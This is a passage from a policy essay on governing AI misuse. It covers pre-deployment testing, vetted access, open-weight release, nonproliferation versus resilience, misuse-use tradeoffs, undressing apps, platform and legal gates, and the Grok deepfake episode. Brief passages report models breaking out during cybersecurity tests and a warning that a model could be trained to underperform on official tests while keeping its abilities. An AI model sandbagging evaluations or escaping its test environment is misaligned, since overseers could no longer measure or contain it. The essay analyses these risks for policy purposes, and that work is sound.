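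A check before internal use matters because the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests involved no public users. Both state laws require large developers to explain how they review risks before using a model "extensively internally", and to send officials regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A short test run might not count as extensive use. Anthropic reported no injuries from the four break-ins and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done, so the break-ins probably would not have met either law's definition of a critical safety incident. Europe's law has a wider gap. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that it excludes models in research or prototyping that are not yet on the market. The test environment was also connected to the internet, and measuring a model's hacking skill would not have changed that.

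Tests can miss a danger or exaggerate it. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery when it released the GPT-4o update. One model outscored most virologists on troubleshooting questions, yet it was among those that gave novices little measurable help in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. The trial was a better test, but such trials are too slow and expensive to run for every new model. Puri warns that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on an official test while keeping the ability being tested. Even an honest developer may not get a clear answer. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed its AI-research threshold, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

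### Release to vetted users first

A developer can give some users access to a model before others. Anthropic's 2024 plans for vetted access set out two criteria, the partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of the intended use. A biologist who met these criteria might use a model with some filters relaxed. The company can log what partners do and withdraw access from any who abuse it.

Developers make most of these decisions, although US export controls in June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. The gate works best when few people have a legitimate need for the most dangerous form of an ability. It suits hacking tools, because the people who need them most urgently are those who maintain important software. Glasswing's partners found thousands of flaws. The gate would work poorly for a general picture editor, because millions of people have harmless uses for one.

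Vetted users can leak a model if they receive its weights. Bernardi and colleagues recount that in 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week someone had leaked the files online. Meta's vetting then no longer controlled who could get the model. A partner who can only send requests to the developer's servers cannot leak the weights, although thieves may still steal them from the developer.

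A staged release also stops being useful when a competitor offers the same ability to everyone, as happened with GPT-2. Mythos Preview's restricted period was more useful because no comparable open model appeared for almost five months, and because defenders had a specific job to do in that time.

### The decision to publish weights

Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer who later learns of a model's dangers cannot change the copies already in circulation. The owner of a closed service can still respond, as X did with Grok.

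That difference gives a developer a reason to wait even when a model is probably safe. Suppose publication would bring the public benefits worth b a month, and waiting d months gives a chance p of discovering a danger that would otherwise do damage H. Waiting is worthwhile if

p × H > b × d

Suppose, using invented figures, that publishing a model's weights would bring benefits worth $10 million a month, but the model has a hidden danger that would do $1 billion of damage. Waiting two months to look for the danger costs $20 million in lost benefits. If the wait has a 5% chance of finding the danger in time, it prevents $50 million of expected damage, so the developer should wait. If the chance is 1%, it prevents only $10 million, so the developer should publish. If an equally capable open model already exists, publishing adds almost no damage, because attackers can use that model instead.

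The developer decides whether to release a model's weights, and usually no law requires it to ask permission. Under SB 53, "deploying" a model includes letting others copy or modify it, so a developer that publishes the weights of a model above the computing threshold has to issue the same report as for a paid service. The European law exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they fall into the systemic-risk class. Neither law requires a longer or stricter check when a release can't be undone.

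Some precautions still work after a model is published. Anderljung and Hazell point out that Stability AI removed sexual material from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, so anyone who downloaded that version got a model that was worse at producing sexual images. The change did not affect version 1.5, which was already public and stayed popular for years. They also suggest that developers build a private detector for an image model's output before publishing the model. Websites could then use the detector to recognise fakes, but forgers could not test their images against it.

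According to Bernardi and colleagues, supporters of open weights say that open models encourage innovation, let outsiders examine how a model works, and keep a few companies from controlling both the market and the decisions about how people may use AI. Anderljung and Hazell add that if academics lose access to leading models, society becomes less able to understand those models' limits. The cases give these claims some support. Hugging Face used an open model to investigate a break-in when closed models' safeguards got in the way, and artists fine-tune open image models on their own work. But nobody has measured these benefits and the harms on a common scale, and the people who benefit are mostly not the people whose faces appear in fake pornography.

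### Nonproliferation, adaptation buffers and resilience

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments should treat the most dangerous AI capabilities much as they treat the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They want to keep such capabilities from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. Under their plan, states would track high-end AI chips and stop smuggling, developers would protect the weights of dangerous models from theft, and safeguards would stop customers from misusing the models.

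Chips matter most in this plan because they are physical objects that officials can count. Sellers would need a licence that identified each chip and its buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips were at their recorded locations. A chip moved across a border without permission could disable itself. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computation that went into a model and its performance on standard tests. If computation determines capability, a group without chips cannot have a dangerous model of its own.

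Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, agrees that terrorists might use AI to cause a catastrophe, but thinks this plan has the wrong target. She distinguishes policies aimed at whichever models are most advanced at the time from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Chip controls can limit who builds the largest models. But a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper to build, so the authorities would have to monitor ever smaller computers and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion because of the traces of uranium in the soil.

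The correlation that Hendrycks and colleagues cite does not answer this objection, because better methods can still reduce the computation a given ability needs. GLM-5.3 is too large for a home computer, so controls on data centres and cloud services could still hinder some criminals. But a Chinese company trained it while American export controls on advanced chips were in force, and then chose to publish the weights. Protecting other companies' weights from theft could not have prevented that.

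Toner would still delay the spread of a dangerous capability, because a delay lengthens the adaptation buffer. The length of the buffer is

date of wide availability − date of a clear forecast

so society can gain time at either end. Developers can keep a capability private for longer, or researchers can see it coming sooner. For advanced hacking, the buffer was about 143 days if it began with the Mythos announcement. If defenders had treated the campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 as their warning, it would have been roughly twice as long, without any further restriction on anyone. That campaign mostly involved simpler break-ins, so it was not a clear forecast of what Mythos could do.

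Forecasts can also be too early. Toner thought the buffer for novices making known pathogens had already begun, citing an OpenAI assessment that its models were close to giving meaningful help. The laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 then found no significant effect. An early warning does little damage if the response is to stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring, which help in any epidemic. Banning a model in response would do more damage.

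A buffer prevents harm only if people use it. Four years passed between DeepNude and the wave of fake nudes in schools, and almost five between Google's voice-cloning paper and the 4chan clips. Both gaps were far longer than the hacking buffer, but the harm still happened. Toner acknowledges that even a well-used buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast, or if a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation more dangerous. She also limits her argument to misuse, and is less confident that adaptation would protect people from AI systems that escaped human control.

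In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan put resilience first, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. They call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single barrier, which one discovery that made training much cheaper could break. The damage would be worse if governments had relied on that barrier and neglected other defences. They also object to restrictions on companies and the public that are meant to stop the few who might commit crimes, especially restrictions based on predictions or imposed by emergency order. They cite as a warning the US government's attempt in the 1990s to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking.

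Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent for resilience is software that finds security flaws automatically. These programs outperformed people for years and were free to everyone, including attackers. Defenders used them to repair their own systems and often benefited more than attackers, because they had fuller access to the systems they were testing. The attacks of autumn 2026 partly support this approach, since the NCSC thought ordinary precautions could have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. They also show its weakness, because many organisations had not taken those precautions despite long-standing advice. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that schools, hospitals and small agencies are poorly defended and that the US government has been slow to help them.

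In practice, their position is close to Toner's. They accept that restricting advanced models might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time. They disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues mainly about how long a restriction can last and how much surveillance it would take to extend it.

A rough calculation shows why the duration matters. If AI became much more helpful to novices, the median forecasts in Parry and colleagues' survey would imply about 400 more expected deaths a year, assuming 100,000 deaths per major outbreak. Delaying that capability by six months would save a total of 200 expected lives. If better screening of orders for biological material halved the added risk, it would save 200 every year, and after the first year it would have saved more than the delay. But if the screening took several years to set up, the delay would be the only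 protection in the meantime.

### When a restriction is worth the lost use

Almost any restriction on a model also blocks legitimate users, a cost that Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They propose weighing it with two ratios. The first compares the harm from misuse with the benefit from use. The second measures how precisely a restriction hits the misuse. Multiplied together, they give

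(misuses ÷ uses) × (harm per misuse ÷ benefit per use) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (effect on each misuse caught ÷ effect on each use caught)

The result is the harm prevented for each unit of benefit lost, so a restriction is worthwhile if it comes out above 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter blocks 60% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. Among requests for business emails, one in 1,000 comes from a fraudster, each fraudulent email does $5 of expected harm, and each honest one is worth $1. For every 1,000 requests, the filter prevents an average of $3 of harm but blocks about $100 worth of honest emails. Among questions about dangerous viruses, only one in a million comes from a would-be attacker, but each of those carries $10 million of expected harm, while an honest answer is worth $5. For every million questions, the filter prevents an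 average of $6 million of harm and blocks about $500,000 worth of honest answers. A filter with the same accuracy is therefore worth using for virology but not for emails, because the possible harm is so much greater.

Anderljung and Hazell conclude that restricting a capability makes sense when later defences are too weak, the harm is severe, or the restriction barely affects legitimate users. Designing toxic chemicals meets the first two conditions. In 2021 two researchers used a drug-discovery program to propose over 40,000 toxic molecules in a few hours on a six-year-old laptop. No compute threshold would cover such programs, but developers could offer them only through a service that withholds the most toxic results from unapproved users. Anderljung and Hazell think screening orders for the ingredients is probably even more important.

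Fraudulent emails fail the test because they look much like marketing. For such emails, the two researchers prefer measures that make misuse traceable, such as recording suspicious requests and investigating customers who make many of them.

Restricting undressing tools would sacrifice almost no legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell name DeepNude as a capability that society should prefer did not exist. Yet none of the compute triggers would have stopped it, because the model was small, could do only one thing, and did not come from a frontier company.

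## Safety gates at the point of use: products, hosts, platforms and law

A tool like DeepNude can fall below every compute threshold, but it still needs somewhere to run, a way for customers to find it and, if it charges, a payment processor. Its pictures also need somewhere to spread. Each of these points can serve as a safety gate, whatever the size of the model.

Since blocked users can try another product or website, the harm a gate prevents is

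harm passing through the gate × share blocked × (1 − share of blocked attempts that succeed elsewhere)

If a filter blocks 90% of attempts but 70% of the blocked attempts succeed elsewhere, it prevents only 27% of the harm. Hardly anyone has measured that second rate, so for most gates we know only what happened at the gate.

### Refusals, identity checks and payments

The safety gate closest to the user is the product's own refusal, and the big undressing sites barely have one. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) describes a test of ten sites that used a photorealistic AI-generated picture to avoid using a real person's photo. No site rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites rely mainly on checkboxes and pop-ups in which users confirm that they have consent. Because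 the picture was synthetic, the test can't show how a site would treat a photo of someone who had refused consent, but the site couldn't learn of her refusal from a checkbox that the user ticks.

General-purpose products can refuse more effectively, as X's filter did in January, if the company assigns staff to the work. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year, or at least 27.8 million per member of a team that size.

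When a model refuses a request, people can also switch to another, as Hugging Face's investigators did with GLM-5.2, and an attacker can do the same.

Payment rules such as X's and ElevenLabs' end free, anonymous use. OpenAI and Anthropic went further by requiring organisations to register to use their strongest hacking models. Some attackers got around such checks by buying access from illegal resellers, which the NCSC named among the sources of cheap AI behind the autumn's attacks. Even then, the checks give the developer an account it can ban.

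### Hosts, app stores and payment companies

Sites that host models can remove many harmful variants at once. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models that imitate real people. Users had already copied many of them, and in July 404 Media reported that more than 5,000 had reappeared on Hugging Face. The ban probably made the variants harder for newcomers to find, but nobody has published download figures for both sites from before and after the ban.

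Cutting off a whole website can have a longer-lasting effect. MrDeepFakes closed after a service provider dropped it, although by then much of the trade had moved to automated undressing sites. Those sites also depend on mainstream companies. Mantzarlis found that they use services from Cloudflare and Google, and that Meta was running advertisements for the platform behind one of them. A few suppliers could therefore disrupt many sites if they were willing to check who their customers are.

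The pressure hasn't visibly shrunk the market so far. The biggest undressing sites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October 2026, compared with a little over 10 million for Indicator's ten sites a year earlier. The two lists may contain different sites, so the figures don't prove a near-fourfold rise, but they show no sign of a decline.

App stores are often the main route to undressing apps, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. Apple and Google removed dozens of these apps in January 2026 after a watchdog group, the Tech Transparency Project, found them on sale. Eleven months later the Commission was still asking both stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps away from users. When an app is removed, its customers can switch to a website or a Telegram bot with slightly more effort. That effort may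 deter a teenager acting on impulse, but it won't stop someone who is determined.

### Platforms and the 48-hour deadline

Platforms can take down a fake after someone posts it. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Hays Post's *FTC* (2026) explains that this duty extends to copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal rule and invites victims to report platforms that miss the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

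A two-day deadline for removal can be too slow when a picture is spreading. Suppose half of a picture's remaining views happen every 12 hours. Even if the victim complains the moment it appears, 94% of the views will have happened by the deadline. Removal after six hours would prevent 71% of them. At the height of the Grok episode, X's chatbot posted nearly a million images of all kinds every two days, and a system that relies on each victim to find her own picture can't keep up with that. It also misses fakes shared in private chats.

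Platforms can act without waiting for a complaint. They can compare new uploads with digital fingerprints of known images, which stops copies but not new fakes. Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, warned companies in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Labels may help with new fakes. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that from 2 December, providers whose generators were on the EU market before August must mark their output as AI-made in a form that software can read. People who run an open model at home may be able to remove the marking.

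A platform's own advertising business can add to the spread of fraud. On 3 December, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reported that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had been seen billions of times in the EU. Some used AI-made or altered footage in which public figures appeared to endorse an investment. Investment fraud has the largest AI-related losses of any crime type in the FBI's figures. The Commission thinks Meta failed to detect fake accounts that posted such advertisements in bulk, although the company had listed the risk in four yearly reports. The Commission suggests that Meta verify advertisers and share warnings with banks. Meta can still contest the findings.

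### Banks, software updates and DNA orders

The last gates stand between a successful deception and the damage. They work whether or not anybody notices that AI was involved.

A bank can delay a large transfer to a new account and call the customer. British banks have had a strong reason to do so since October 2024, when they became legally required to refund most victims tricked into sending money to fraudsters, up to £85,000 per case. Fraudsters can respond by asking for cryptocurrency or gift cards, which banks find harder to trace or recover.

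In computer security the equivalent is an installed update, such as Mozilla's October fix for Firefox. Attackers can then look for people who haven't installed it, or for organisations that have left a password exposed.

Companies that make DNA to order can check each request against a list of dangerous sequences. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in the journal *Science* that screening software had missed many AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers on an update that caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Better AI had weakened the screening, but the update came before anyone was known to have exploited the gap. Screening covers only orders placed with companies that use it, and many countries don't require it.

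### The law on sexual fakes in late 2026

Four laws do most of the work, and they apply at different steps.

| Law | Whom it binds | Main duty | Maximum fine for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Platforms that host users' content | Remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request | Civil penalty for each violation |
| EU AI Act, as amended | Suppliers and users of AI systems | Not to supply or use systems for intimate fakes without consent, or for child abuse material | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
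| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Assess and reduce the risks of their services | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| UK Online Safety Act | Services on which users share content | Assess risks, limit illegal content and remove it swiftly | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |

The EU's ban, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems intended for making the forbidden material, as well as general systems if such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result and the supplier lacks reasonable safeguards. The second part matters most for products like Grok, and it applies regardless of computing power or company size. For systems built to make intimate images, the regulation calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the pictured person's consent. A checkbox ticked by the uploader seems unlikely to qualify.

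The EU ban excludes realistic, partially nude pictures in which no intimate parts are visible, even though The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* calls the ban direct fallout from the Grok scandal. Many of the images Grok's account made in January showed women in bikinis or underwear, so the ban would not cover them, although other laws might. The Take It Down Act has a similar gap because its definition of an intimate image mostly depends on nudity or sexual conduct.

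Enforcement has only begun. On the day the ban started, Mantzarlis could still open nine of the ten most-visited undressing sites from Germany and Italy. Inspectors will also have trouble testing a site's safeguards without uploading a real person's photo, so Mantzarlis suggests letting them use photos that volunteers have donated. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the bans through the wrong procedure when the AI Act already had a process for reviewing its list of prohibitions.

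Britain relies more on criminal law. Since February 2026 it has been an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Ministers used the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, to target the tools. One new offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, covers making, possessing or supplying software designed to generate child abuse images. Another covers supplying tools designed to undress people in images. Both offences depend on what the software is designed to do, so they are harder to apply to a general picture editor with weak filters than the EU's ban is.

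A broad ban can conflict with free-speech law, at least in the United States. Minnesota passed a law against undressing technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Techdirt's Mike Masnick, a critic of xAI, argued that the law was probably unconstitutional because it was so broad.

### What regulators did about Grok

Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026, within two weeks of the surge. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) found that some pornography remained visible to accounts without an age check. X then corrected this problem, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, on which it had still made no finding.

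The law limits what Ofcom can do about Grok. Its investigation covers X but not xAI, which develops Grok, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law*. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* adds that the current rules restrict action against standalone chatbots. So the same model can be covered by the law on a social network but largely not in its own app. Ofcom can ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from a platform, or to block the platform. *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of ‘high bar’* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Ofcom said its investigation would have to meet a high bar before it sought such measures.

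The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished in early December. Individual users faced consequences sooner. Techdirt reports that police arrested several people for using Grok to make child abuse images, in some cases after X reported them. Victims have sued xAI, which has also sued a user.

### Rules triggered by reach

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. They must assess and reduce the risks their services create, and pay for an independent audit. The threshold is based on the number of users, so these duties apply to X even though a picture-editing feature needs no frontier model.

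The undressing sites have too few EU users to meet the law's threshold. The biggest ones together drew 6.3 million EU visits in October 2026. Even if every visit had come from a different person and all of them had gone to one site, that site would have had only a seventh of the users needed. The law can reach such sites indirectly, because the app stores and search engines that lead people to them are above the threshold. Grok's own app was probably also below the threshold in late 2025, since more than half of its estimated 83.5 million users would have had to live in the EU to reach it.

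The AI Act's threshold of 10,000 registered business users is far lower, but it applies to developers of general-purpose models and does not cover a niche app with a million private users.

Both rules depend on how many people already use something, so a company can make an access jump without crossing either threshold. X had more than 45 million users both before and after Grok's editing feature arrived.

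The Digital Services Act partly allows for this. A platform must assess risks every year and before it adds a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. Britain's Online Safety Act requires services of any size to carry out a new assessment before any significant change. According to Vergnolle, none of X's three yearly reports in the EU mentioned Grok as a risk. In one, X called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a low risk. In Vergnolle's view, X should have included Grok because it was either part of X or a related system.

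### A safety review when access changes

A more general rule would require a safety review whenever a company greatly widens access to an AI system, even if the model stays the same. Such a rule would have to define access by more than whether a model is public. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks systems on six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Grok's move into X would hardly change its level on that scale, because the company hosted the model before and after.

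*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates releasing a system from making it accessible. It divides access into resourcing (the money and computers needed), technical usability (the skill needed) and utility (such as which languages and media the system handles). It also argues that as more people gain access, the company finds it harder to notice misuse and intervene. These categories help identify changes that might call for a review, though the paper doesn't propose one.

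| Change in access | Earlier case | What a review might have found |
|---|---|---|
| Free product with an easy interface | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Mass-produced text, a risk OpenAI had described in 2019 |
| Steep price cut | GPT-3.5 for developers, March 2023 | Little, since no surge in harm stands out afterwards |
| Published weights | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Sexual fakes of real people, which appeared within a month |
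| Integration into a large platform | Grok's editing feature on X, December 2025 | Undressing requests, which X users were already making |

Price is the weakest trigger. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of a given ability falls 13-fold a year, so it drops tenfold in about 11 months without any single large cut. A company could also avoid a rule about tenfold cuts by halving its price four times. A better trigger would be the company's own forecast of new users, added up over a year, which companies already make to plan how many computers they need.

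The company would have to run the review, because outsiders rarely know about a launch in advance, but the team launching the product shouldn't make the final decision. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a division of labour that would fit. Under this code for general-purpose models, some people own a risk, others support and monitor them, others provide independent assurance, and others oversee the whole process. When a platform adds another company's model, both companies should take part, since the developer knows what the model can do and the platform knows its users.

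A regulator could then check the result. Ofcom has shown that it can run its own tests. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* describes a plan for Ofcom's researchers to examine X and Grok using accounts they controlled. The audit was scheduled for February and March 2026, after the surge. A review of access changes would need to run the same test before the full launch.

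The review could be quick for common harms. Suppose X had first given the editing feature to 1% of its users, and they had made about 4,900 images a day, 1% of the daily number Grok's account later posted. One person could check a random 500 of them in a little over eight hours, at a minute each. If half were sexualised, the reviewer could estimate the share at between about 46% and 54%, which would be precise enough to decide to delay the launch. Users in a trial may behave differently from a crowd following a trend, but X users had been making undressing requests for months.

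The delay would usually be a bigger burden than the checking itself. Solaiman and colleagues list competition among the pressures to launch faster and reduce friction, and a company that waits two weeks may lose customers to one that doesn't. Wider access also benefits people, including researchers and speakers of languages that earlier products served badly. A rule that covered every discount and new button would waste a lot of time, so it should apply only to large increases in the number of people using a function with a known misuse.

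A trial reveals little about rare harms. If one use in a million leads to a disaster, a trial with 100,000 uses has about a 90% chance of producing none. To guard against those harms, developers need to test the model's abilities before anyone outside gets access.

The strongest objection is that X already had a similar duty in both the EU and Britain. Vergnolle similarly asks whether Europe needs new rules or should enforce the ones it has. A new trigger would add something only if skipping the review had an immediate consequence. For example, a law could forbid the launch until the regulator had received the assessment, without requiring the regulator to approve it. An omission like X's would then be obvious on launch day, though a company could still file a poor assessment and call the risk low.

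### Why the review works badly for open weights

The original developer of an open-weight model controls only one change in access, which is publishing the weights. It can do a review first, as Z.ai did during its two-week delay, but it can't try the release on 1% of the public and then withdraw it if the trial goes badly.

Much of the growth in access after a model's release comes from people other than its developer. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took at least $200,000 worth of graphics chips, so publishing the weights did not let people run it on home computers. Access widens again when a cloud company rents the model out cheaply, somebody makes a smaller version or a hobbyist builds an easy interface. No one person decides on all of this, and some of the people involved are anonymous. Someone reviewing Stable Diffusion on the day of its release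 could not have examined the cheap fine-tuning techniques that spread a month later.

At least two of the undressing sites that Mantzarlis examined sent users' photos to a model they labelled Qwen, the name of a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba would have no direct way to stop a site that ran its own copy, but the EU's ban applies to the site. Alexandersson (2026) points out in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* that the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software doesn't protect forbidden systems, but he finds it unclear whether the ban also covers people who only distribute weights.

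The duty to review could instead fall on companies that make open models easier to use, such as large hosting sites and cloud services. These companies can see when downloads or rentals of a risky model rise sharply and can stop offering it. Solaiman and colleagues note that removing weights from such sites can limit malicious users' access. Hugging Face did this in 2022 with a model trained on 4chan posts.
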